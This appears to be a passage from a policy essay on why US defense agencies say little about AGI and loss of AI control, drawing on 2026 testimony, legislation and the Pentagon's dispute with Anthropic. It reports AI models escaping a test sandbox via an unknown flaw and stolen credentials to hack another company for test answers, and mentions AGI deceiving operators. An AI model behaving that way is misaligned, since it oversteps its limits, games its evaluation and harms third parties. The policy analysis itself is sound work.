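In January 2017, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reported on a study of AI that the Pentagon had requested. The group described AGI as a small field without rapid progress and said that much of the public fear about AI came from dire predictions about AGI. It recommended that the Pentagon keep any investment in AGI modest. JASON was more concerned that ordinary deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, was hard to verify and hold to account in military use.

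That was a reasonable basis for silence in 2017, but it depended on slow progress. By August 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies had signed an open letter warning that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. But government policy has moved toward faster adoption. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and adopt frontier models more quickly, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount.

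If any Pentagon office were going to talk about AGI, the CDAO would be an obvious candidate. Its chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), gave written testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee on May 14. He named three main dangers:

- China's government has invested heavily in the energy and computing power that AI needs.
- Iranian drones and missiles have struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.
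- Cheap drones force defenders to fire missiles worth millions of dollars at targets worth $20,000.

Stanley never mentions AGI, loss of control or the chance of an AI system malfunctioning. The word "alignment" appears once, in a sentence about coordinating with an Energy Department program.

However, the testimony is a request for support, and Stanley writes that the investments required "will be significant, because they must be." He wants to extend the department's AI tools to more than three million users and to build what he calls the AI Arsenal. This would include national computing centers of at least 100 megawatts to train large models on classified data, regional centers a tenth of that size, and portable units for troops in the field.

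He also makes the Chinese lead look larger than his own figures justify. He says the Chinese state has put $150 billion to $300 billion into energy and computing for AI over recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal spending in the United States. But he leaves out the private spending on AI infrastructure, which he put at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone three pages earlier, although he advises the Pentagon to rely on private industry. Each number may be correct, like the avalanche stories in Friedman's example. The CDAO can evidently warn about a rival in the conventional way when it wants computing power.

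Stanley and the practitioners disagree most clearly about speed. He says AI tools have cut the time needed for targeting "from days into seconds" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in 2026, and he treats this only as an achievement. In the survey, respondents ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the greatest risk of military AI.

His silence about AGI is still fairly weak evidence. The CDAO exists to spread AI through the department, so it has little reason to publicize AI's dangers. Silence from officials whose job is to set priorities or warn of threats is stronger evidence.

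### Strategies and threat assessments

The Pentagon published its latest National Defense Strategy on January 23, 2026. DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026) quotes Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying that the strategy mentions AI once, in a passage about factories. The strategy describes the world largely by place and enemy. *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* (McBrien, 2026) lists sections on the homeland and hemisphere, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An AI system that nobody directs would be hard to fit into that scheme.

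But the strategy barely mentions technology of any kind. DefenseScoop found that the 2022 version referred to technology more than 70 times and the 2018 version more than 20 times. The new one doesn't mention hypersonic weapons, quantum computing or directed-energy weapons such as lasers, though earlier strategies treated them as central to American military power. The absence of AGI from the 34-page document is therefore weak evidence of how seriously the Pentagon takes it.

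The intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment is a better test because its purpose is to warn. The 2026 edition, released on March 18, has a section on technological challenges that covers AI and quantum computing (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). AI is far more prominent than in the previous two editions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies mostly present AI as something that strengthens existing enemies, and they name China as the most capable competitor. They also caution that autonomous weapons need careful engineering before armies deploy them widely.

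Tulsi Gabbard (2026), who presented the assessment to the Senate as director of national intelligence, came closest to an official warning about loss of control. She said humans must remain in control of AI and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Taken literally, this describes active loss of control. But her next sentence was about China, and she did not say which machines she meant, when they might appear or what anyone should do about them.

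Gabbard was much more specific about missiles. She named five countries that are developing missiles able to reach the United States, and American agencies expect the number of such missiles to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. She did not mention AGI, although the median forecast in the survey is that it will arrive in 2032.

Political pressure may explain some of what intelligence officials leave out. Gabbard told senators that the assessment followed the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. Defense One points out that the assessment contains no meaningful discussion of AI-generated disinformation, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. Since then, the administration had dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation. Practitioners ranked this danger second among all AI threats, so the agencies are unlikely to have stopped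 believing in it. If they can drop one AI danger because their political superiors do not want to hear about it, they might avoid AGI for the same reason. This would be a fifth explanation, in addition to the four barriers, and it fits the period since January 2025 better than the years before, when President Biden's administration spoke more freely about AI risk. Yet even the 2024 assessment focused on new chemical weapons, surveillance and fake content, according to Defense One.

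The 2026 assessment was also cautious on subjects other than AI. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) approved of the attention to AI but accused the agencies of hedging on enemy cyber operations and on how a crisis over Taiwan would most likely unfold.

Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made a stronger claim about AI to a House subcommittee considering the fiscal 2027 budget. He called it "almost certainly" the most influential technology for future warfare, because it could improve everything from electronic warfare to logistics. He was discussing how adversaries will use new technology to modernize their forces. A member of Congress could take his claim as a reason to collect more intelligence on China or to buy more AI, but it gives no reason to worry about whether anyone can control the AI the United States already has.

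### Dissent from inside

One person inside the defense establishment, Ben Zweibelson, has strongly warned about AGI. He directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026), an article published by Marine Corps University Press in February 2026, he expects AI to surpass human ability within a decade and thinks that 2027 to 2030 may be humanity's most dangerous years. He argues that a nuclear weapon does only what its designers built it to do, whereas AGI could adopt new goals and deceive its operators. He believes neither deterrence nor command would work with AGI, because both assume weapons that obey.

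He also thinks a country might launch a nuclear strike before AGI exists if it expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage, because its last chance to act comes just before the rival succeeds. After AGI arrives, he imagines "phantasmal war", in which AI attacks a society's ability to tell what is real and people might lose without noticing that a war had happened.

Zweibelson supports these claims mainly with fictional scenarios and books and essays by people who already expect superintelligence. He also uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably and so doesn't explain how a system that merely matches people would come to overpower them.

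Zweibelson's account shows why the services might not welcome the subject. He predicts that AGI will replace existing armed forces outright and that human pilots, sailors and tank crews will have no place on future battlefields. Friedman expects agencies to avoid changes of doctrine, and it is hard to imagine a larger one. Zweibelson's practical advice is far more conventional. He wants export controls, sanctions, better security at AI laboratories and more computing infrastructure on American soil, so that the United States can reach AGI a year or two before China and use the time to reduce the risks. An official who cared only about beating China could support most of these measures.

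The article carries the usual disclaimer that the views are Zweibelson's own. The Marine Corps let its university press publish the alarm, which is some evidence against strict censorship, but publication does not amount to an endorsement by the Marine Corps or Space Command. Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI center, signed the survey's foreword after he retired. He and Reiner urge the government to reorganize around AI and to build its own capacity to test it.

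### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is a civilian body within the science ministry, not the Ministry of Defence. In August 2026 it published its own report on one of that summer's incidents, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite. A British official worried about uncontrolled AI can therefore take the problem to the institute without persuading an armed service to adopt it. The United States has a smaller civilian counterpart in the Commerce Department, so the Pentagon may be silent partly because its officials believe the subject is someone else's job.

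Most of the public American evidence about China concerns what its military wants to buy. Adams reports that China seeks to dominate AI and several other technologies, and that its armed forces are trying to build them into their weapons and command systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military purchasing documents that found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. Chinese officers may also worry about losing control of military AI systems, but an American intelligence agency would have little reason to publicize those worries in a budget hearing, because they make China look less threatening. China's political leaders have endorsed at least one limit on AI, when President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

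### What classified work could hide

The published defense strategy is only a summary. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* explains that the law requires the Pentagon to give Congress the full strategy in classified form. Adams told the House that more detail was available at higher classifications. The classified strategy or the material Adams mentioned could contain a long analysis of AGI.

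Secrecy does not normally stop agencies from warning the public, though. Adams's open statement estimates how many missiles China has in each range class, from about 900 short-range missiles to 400 that can cross oceans. The methods behind those estimates are secret. An agency that wanted public support for a program on AGI could likewise publish its conclusion and withhold the evidence.

A defense agency might not need public support, since it could be making its case about AGI in closed hearings to the members of Congress who control defense budgets. But the missile gap became a campaign issue even though the estimates behind it were top secret, and a costly AGI program would be difficult to keep entirely secret for long.

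Loss of control of America's own AI systems is the subject most likely to stay secret. An official can warn about Chinese AI without revealing much that China does not know, but explaining how an American system escaped its operators' control would show enemies where to attack it and embarrass the office that bought it.

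## No owning service and no budget line

During the missile gap, the Air Force would have bought, based and commanded the missiles that its own estimates seemed to justify. That made it the threat's owner, and it already had budget lines that a frightened Congress could enlarge. Two of the proposed explanations for the silence about AGI are that no defense organization is in this position. Put together, they make the following argument:

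- Defense agencies mostly warn about threats when they would run the response and receive the money for it.
- No defense agency would run the response to AGI and receive money for it.
- Defense agencies therefore do not warn about AGI.

The opening premise has exceptions, such as the State Department's intelligence chief during the missile gap, whose department did not buy missiles. The premise also overlooks that an ambitious agency can raise an alarm to become the owner of a threat, as some agency usually must when the threat is new. So the argument holds only if the agencies that could take on AGI do not want to, which depends on what each would gain and lose.

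### Candidates for the job

The military services have the most money and the most support in Congress. They can use a warning that China is ahead in AI to request drones and software, but a warning about losing control of AI supports few requests and is mainly a reason to delay equipment they have already decided to buy. If Zweibelson is right that AGI will replace pilots, sailors and tank crews, AGI is also a reason to shrink the services. Officers also don't get promoted to general for keeping AI systems under control.

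The CDAO has the best formal claim to the issue. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that Congress put the CDAO in charge of a team that must write a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028. "Major" means at least 500 users a year, and anything still in research or testing is exempt, so the Pentagon's most capable system could go unassessed if it were experimental and had only a few dozen users.

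The CDAO could cite the risk of losing control of AI to claim more authority over other offices, but it would be warning people about its own products. Stanley (2026) says in *Written Statement for the Record* that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, has more than 1.2 million users. They have deployed over 60,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. He says more than 30,000 people have been trained, or about one user in forty.

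Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from Michael's office and two others before formal development begins, so Michael already has some power to block one. The office could gain research programs on defending against enemy AI, but it would probably get less credit for delaying an American system.

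For Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), one can only reason from their missions. An AI system that copied itself from one network to another would look much like an intruder, and Cyber Command already has people who hunt intruders. Its mission is the closest match in the Pentagon by the tests of fit set out earlier. But frontier models mostly run in private American data centers, where the military has limited authority. The command would also take responsibility for a fight it might lose, as the cybersecurity specialists in the practitioner survey recognized.

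The NSA's AI Security Center works against foreign states, and a model that escapes by itself has no state behind it. The NSA would learn more about frontier models if it took on this problem, but it already has a role in classified testing, which it can do without frightening the public. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, proposes that a national laboratory or a research center such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute bring national security concerns to the companies' safety standards. Nguyen does not suggest a larger role for the NSA.

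So the second premise mostly holds, though for different reasons in each case. The services have little to gain, the CDAO has a conflict of interest, and the NSA has a narrower job that it can do quietly. Cyber Command fits less well because it could plausibly handle part of the problem. It has still not asked for that work in public, so a lack of suitable units can't be the whole explanation.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

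Congress tried to make the Pentagon assign responsibility for AGI. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced the forerunner of Section 1535 on July 31, 2025. His bill was mainly about adopting AGI. It called for ethical and policy guardrails and for options to finance AGI, such as purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. DefenseScoop reported that the compromise House and Senate negotiators published in December replaced the financing ideas with duties to mitigate risk, prevent misuse and study how humans could override AI.

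The enacted version, in AGORA's copy, names thirteen officials to the committee. All but the CDAO's chief have main jobs outside AI. Besides studying adversaries, they must write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, and work out how advanced AI would affect commanders. They must also estimate the money, people and infrastructure that AI will require. The members include the comptroller, who runs the Pentagon's budget.

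Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy senior members will hand the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the harder disagreements. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it may hold just three or four meetings before the report is due on January 31, 2027. But similar committees have helped the Pentagon modernize its software and develop autonomous systems, so the format may still work.

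It is not clear that the committee exists. The deadline for creating it was April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of June 30, no public document showed that the Pentagon had created the committee or that it had met, although Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either event, so the committee may have met quietly. But an organization that wanted to use AGI to gain authority would have had good reason to publicize the committee's first meeting.

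The committee's schedule also limits its influence on the budget. By law the president's budget request for fiscal 2028 is due on February 1, 2027, the day after the committee's report, and the services will have settled their plans for that year long before then. The first budget the report could shape from the beginning is for fiscal 2029, which starts in October 2028. The committee expires on December 31, 2027, nine months before that year starts, so it could not defend any program it had recommended.

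### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill that would have given AGI something much closer to an owner. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the CDAO, with its own hiring authority and annual reports to Congress. At least half of its technical staff would have needed a graduate degree in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and some of them would have spent 90 days or more working at AI companies.

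The initiative would have defined tiers of AGI, run war games about AGI crises and planned how the government should respond. Every general and admiral would have taken a course covering AI safety, alignment and control. An office with these duties would have employed trained people whose careers depended on AGI, and they would presumably have talked about it.

But most of the amendment is about other countries, so even the new owner would have spent much of its time on traditional threats. Two of the initiative's three stated purposes are to compete with China and other adversaries and to counter their AI. A special team would have kept a classified database of Chinese military AI programs and the key people in them. The amendment addresses loss of control less directly, by listing "model autonomy" and "strategic deception" among the capabilities that the Pentagon should define.

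Harrigan also wanted the CDAO to assess the value of a secure, Pentagon-led project to build AGI. Such a project could become enormous, so if officials simply wanted the largest possible budget, as Niskanen first assumed, they should already have been asking for it. But Stanley had told Congress a month earlier that the CDAO should use private investment rather than try to outspend it.

The CDAO had another reason to be unenthusiastic. Besides giving the CDAO new authority, the amendment would have required a report to Congress on how well the office had done its existing job, including its "specific deficiencies" in organization, staff and results.

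It is unclear whether Harrigan's amendment got any further than being filed. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, and whatever the House passes must then survive negotiations with the Senate. In July, Basumallik and colleagues summarized the fiscal 2027 bills and listed provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI, but no AGI office. The amendment specifies no funding, so even if it passed, the CDAO would have to find the money elsewhere.

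In Friedman's account of the iron triangle, the services issue warnings and members of Congress repeat them. But on AGI, members of Congress have asked the questions, and the Pentagon has been slow to answer.

### How a threat becomes a budget line

The government normally funds its response to a military threat through a series of steps. A service or command states a requirement, an official description of something its forces need and lack. An acquisition office turns the requirement into a program with a manager, a schedule and an estimated cost. The program has to win a place in its service's spending plan, then in the Pentagon's, and then in the president's budget request. In Congress, the armed services committees authorize it and the appropriations committees separately provide the money. A contractor then hires people, which gives their members of Congress a reason to vote for the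 program again. Section 1535 belongs to an authorization act, so a more generous version would still have needed the appropriators' agreement.

Cheap drones go through this system easily, while loss of control gets stuck near the beginning.

| Step | Cheap drones and missiles | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Stop a $20,000 drone without firing a missile worth millions | No agreed statement of what forces must be able to do |
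| Program | Existing drone and air defense offices | A temporary committee and a proposed office inside the CDAO |
| Money | Billions of dollars for unmanned systems through Congress's reconciliation bill | No dedicated money for the committee in the fiscal 2026 act, and no sum in the fiscal 2027 amendment |
| Contractors and districts | Factories that make drones, interceptors and sensors | Small teams of testing specialists |

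The drone figures come from Stanley, who uses them to make the requirement obvious. If a "multi-million-dollar" missile costs at least $2 million, the defender is spending at least a hundred times as much as the attacker. That ratio is easy to understand, and a program manager can measure progress against it. Drones may also be getting a dedicated owner, since Defense One reported in September 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned an "Autonomous Warfare Command".

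Nobody has set a comparable number for loss of control, such as how many escaped AI systems the armed forces should be able to stop at once, and how fast. Until somebody does, an acquisition office can't tell what to buy, and the comptroller can't estimate what it would cost. Harrigan's amendment partly tried to solve this problem, since the definitions and war games were supposed to inform the Pentagon's requirements.

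Funding may be hard to get even after someone writes the requirement. Suppose the Pentagon set up an office of 200 specialists to test whether AI systems would resist human control. At $400,000 a year for each specialist, including equipment, the office would cost $80 million a year, about the price of one modern fighter jet. That might be an excellent use of money, but the office would create few jobs in few places and attract hardly any lobbying.

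Protection against loss of control could be expensive, though. The Pentagon could build backup networks that work without AI, or large isolated computing centers for studying dangerous systems. Contractors would be happy to supply either. The budget explanation therefore has to be that nobody has yet designed such a project and found a sponsor for it.

### Maven and the AI Arsenal

The Pentagon already has many budget lines for AI, which seems to contradict the idea that there is no budget line to defend. The best known pays for the Maven Smart System, which began in 2017 as an attempt to help intelligence analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. According to Stanley, it now gives more than 50,000 users, from front-line operators to the president, a shared picture of a war. Together with a related data platform, it helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in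 the campaign against Iran. The Pentagon is now making Maven a program of record, meaning one with approved requirements and funding planned over several years.

Maven had been running for about nine years by then, and it had advantages that a program on loss of control would lack. It started from a problem that service members complained about, and its engineers sat beside the analysts to learn what they needed. Stanley criticizes traditional programs of record, which he says often delivered equipment that was already obsolete. He still wants Maven to become one, presumably because planned funding is useful even if the process that provides it is slow.

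An alarm about AGI would not help Maven, because commanders want the same software whether AGI arrives in 2032 or never. An alarm about loss of control could hurt Maven, since Stanley promotes the system mainly for its speed and a worried Congress might want to slow it down.

The AI Arsenal, Stanley's planned network of computing centers, is a more interesting case. Its regional centers would adapt models to local needs, such as recognizing the dialects in intercepted messages, and its portable units would analyze drone footage where there is no connection to the outside. Stanley plans to put the national centers next to power plants that the services want for their bases, so the services and the districts around those bases would benefit too. (He credits the Pentagon with 640 million acres of land to build on, which is roughly what the entire federal government owns.)

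If officials warned that China was about to reach AGI, Congress might well pay for more and larger national centers. So this kind of AGI alarm does have a budget line, and Stanley's job is to argue for that money. Yet Stanley cited Chinese spending figures and Iranian attacks on data centers, and never mentioned AGI. The lack of a budget line can't explain that choice. Perhaps ordinary rivalry with China was enough to justify the computers, and mentioning AGI would only have invited awkward questions about what the term means. Or perhaps Stanley doesn't expect AGI soon. Either way, the budget explanation accounts for silence about loss of control much better than for silence about Chinese AGI.

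Defense agencies already have budgets for AI programs, which give them an interest in public confidence that AI works and that people can control it. This interest may discourage warnings about loss of control more than the lack of a budget line for artificial general intelligence does.

### The Los Alamos proposal

If owners raise alarms, an organization that already has supercomputers and scientists should warn about AI in ways that call for more of both. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy, is a test case. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) was written by two laboratory employees and a guest scientist there. It argues that AI could undermine the whole American system of defense, and that existing programs cannot "preserve national security" on their own, so the country also needs entirely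 new protections.

Their main argument is that, because of AI, the Pentagon can no longer safely assume that science will advance at a familiar pace. The Pentagon makes that assumption when it buys missiles and submarines that it expects to use until late in this century. One AI system produced nearly 400,000 candidates for stable new inorganic materials, as many as researchers would have found in 160 years at their earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. An adversary who made similar progress in weapons research could find a way to defeat an American system before it entered service.

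Generous and colleagues also compare the costs of research by people and by AI. Six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might need a year and more than a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most of the ideas would be bad, but at that price it would hardly matter. Countries would then compete less for brilliant people and more for computing power and energy.

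Generous and colleagues then propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility at the national laboratories where AI agents would search for new threats and new weapons. They support the proposal with what they call a reasonable guess that adversaries are already using AI agents to evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs every week, or soon will be, but they offer no direct evidence for it. They also say that, as far as they know, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but that the lack of public evidence should not comfort anyone because other countries would keep such a discovery secret. That is a fair point, though the Air Force once argued much the same about hidden Soviet missiles.

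The paper therefore looks like the kind of warning that the organizational explanations predict. It comes from a laboratory whose AI office helped fund it, and it proposes a facility that the laboratories would run. It also had an audience with money, since it mentions that senior officials were already discussing a national investment. Generous and colleagues may still be right.

What they say about loss of control fits less neatly. They take it seriously, and warn that a "rogue" AI might be impossible to deter because it would not fear punishment as a government does. They ask for three things:

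- Government scientists should monitor the danger, ideally with a computer cut off from all networks on which they could study rogue AI.
- The government should be more secretive about how it detects malicious AI, since new models learn from whatever it publishes.
- Dedicated teams should stand ready, with resources in place, in case a malicious system escapes human control.

None of these is on their list of steps the laboratories could take immediately, but the AI Factory is. That ranking fits the theory that organizations put their own specialty first. But a strict version of the theory would predict that weapons scientists ignore loss of control, and these did not. An isolated machine for studying rogue AI is also equipment a computing laboratory would like to have. Someone in American defense could therefore evidently benefit from this alarm, and it may matter that the Los Alamos authors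 work outside the Pentagon and have no AI products to protect.

This is only one paper, and the authors may simply believe what they wrote. They also complain that they and their colleagues have "so far not been effective in warning" that existing plans may fail, so having an owner's motives does not guarantee being listened to.

### Whether the Super Intelligence Force is an owner

Between September 29 and October 15, 2026, the Trump administration officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", reached an accord with companies and created a task force. The new name does not affect ownership. It applies to official communications and other documents that are not laws, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), so the wording of Section 1535 stays the same. The Pentagon might relabel a budget line for AI software as Super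 Intelligence and keep buying the same software.

The accord is a set of voluntary promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX about internal controls, outside evaluation and board supervision. President Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding". On December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Because the companies will hire the auditors, none of this creates a defense program.

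The task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, has a better claim to be an owner. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael from the Pentagon. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff. Trump didn't say what powers the group would have when he announced it on October 4 (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its task is a mediator's, since *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes it as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

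The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends on February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due. The leaders asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", which is close to loss of control. No earlier defense or intelligence document gave that subject as much prominence. But all four leaders have other full-time jobs, and the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Nguyen expects the group to let industry lead on safety and to offer mostly voluntary guidance.

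The task force is not yet an owner by the definition used here. It has the president's attention, but its powers are vague, its leaders have other jobs, and nobody's career depends on it. It could still produce an owner. Stan reports that Michael will build a system for AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its limits) and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A permanent reporting system would need staff, who would collect evidence about AI systems that misbehave and would have a reason to tell Congress about it when their budget came up for renewal.

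Clayton is now responsible for both the task force and the Annual Threat Assessment, which the intelligence agencies usually publish in March, so the 2027 edition will be a good test of whether ownership matters. Gabbard's 2026 edition had one vague sentence about AI systems that act against American interests. If officials warn about the threats they own, the next edition should say a good deal more. A longer passage would not prove this, because the escapes of summer 2026 also gave honest analysts more to report. Another single sentence would be harder to explain, since the threat would have had an owner and the agencies would have had better evidence.

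## A technology built by private companies

Clayton's analysts will depend on a few private companies for much of what they know about frontier AI. In most of the cases behind the theory of threat inflation, the government had the best information about the threat and also paid for the weapons that would counter it. Private development could discourage defense agencies from raising the AGI alarm in three ways:

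- The companies know more about the technology, so they can contradict an agency that exaggerates.
- The Pentagon buys the companies' models, so a warning would reflect badly on its own purchases.
- Investors and customers pay for the development of AGI, so a Pentagon warning would not decide whether anyone builds it.

Private development can't fully explain why defense agencies haven't raised the alarm, since the internet is also mostly a civilian technology and they have warned loudly about attacks on it.

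### Who knows more about frontier AI

The public could not check the Air Force's figures during the missile gap, but some officials now have worse AI tools than the public does. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Anthropic's model, Claude, at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and part of the difference arises because the Pentagon's platform does not connect to the official's inbox. But President Trump made a similar complaint in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5. He gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that their staff would have AI as good as the public's.

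News of dangerous behavior by AI models also tends to come from companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, another AI company. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the break-in and told law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing. The evidence belonged to the two companies, so no defense agency could decide how much of it to release.

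Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned about an AI model in May 2026, after its developer, Anthropic, did. The company had announced that the model, Mythos, was too good at finding hidden software flaws to release publicly. Michael then called Mythos "a separate national security moment" and said the government had to strengthen its networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026).

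The Pentagon does know more than the companies about how its own forces use AI. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. If a model misbehaved while helping to choose targets, the Pentagon would probably find out first and could keep the incident secret.

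An agency can exaggerate a threat it knows little about. In 1960 the Air Force exaggerated the size of the Soviet missile force with very little evidence, but its audience had no better source. If an agency exaggerated what today's AI can do, engineers could run the model and publish results that contradicted the agency.

### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other AI companies received contracts at the same time, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. For a while Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network. Together with the Maven system, it suggested hundreds of targets in the war with Iran.

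On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on networks that carry secret and top-secret information. NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. An official who warned that such models might escape human control would have to explain why the department was connecting them to these networks. Much of the department therefore now has the same conflict of interest as the CDAO.

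NSPM-11 makes the position more awkward, because the president has ordered agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. But Trump also required that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. He told agencies to prioritize research on these qualities. An agency that achieved all this would have done much to prevent loss of control.

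However, the memorandum treats control as something a buyer can specify and doesn't raise the possibility that no company yet knows how to provide it. It is more concrete about suppliers. Agencies must make sure that none can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. On control, then, the drafters seem to have worried most about losing it to a supplier.

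### The dispute with Anthropic

The supplier was probably Anthropic. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned Michael in writing that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

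Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions if it refused. The supply chain designation is for companies that might spy on or sabotage the government, so it was hardly consistent with treating Anthropic as essential under the act.

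Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

The alarm the Pentagon raised about AI in 2026 was about a company, Anthropic. Michael's justification, a four-page memorandum, relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military had installed it. Anthropic knew how its product worked and showed in court that it had no such access. The government's lawyers backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the argument that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

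That concession supports the idea that customers avoid criticizing what they buy. If Claude was dangerous because nobody fully understands what happens inside it, the models replacing it were just as dangerous, but the Pentagon warned only about the supplier it was dropping.

The dispute was not about AGI, though, and the Pentagon had a serious argument. Most people would want elected leaders and military commanders, not a software company, to decide which lawful operations the armed forces conduct. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot rely on a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. People who accept this argument can still worry about AI systems that nobody controls.

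Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. By then the practical question was largely settled, since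 Michael had said in September that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models.

The appeals court's decision also weakens the argument about information, because it suggests that judges may defer to an agency even when a better-informed company can expose its exaggeration. Anthropic knew far more about Claude than the Pentagon did and disputed its factual claims. Two of three judges still found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the model's design. In April the same court had been reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during a war.

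### Money that does not depend on the Pentagon

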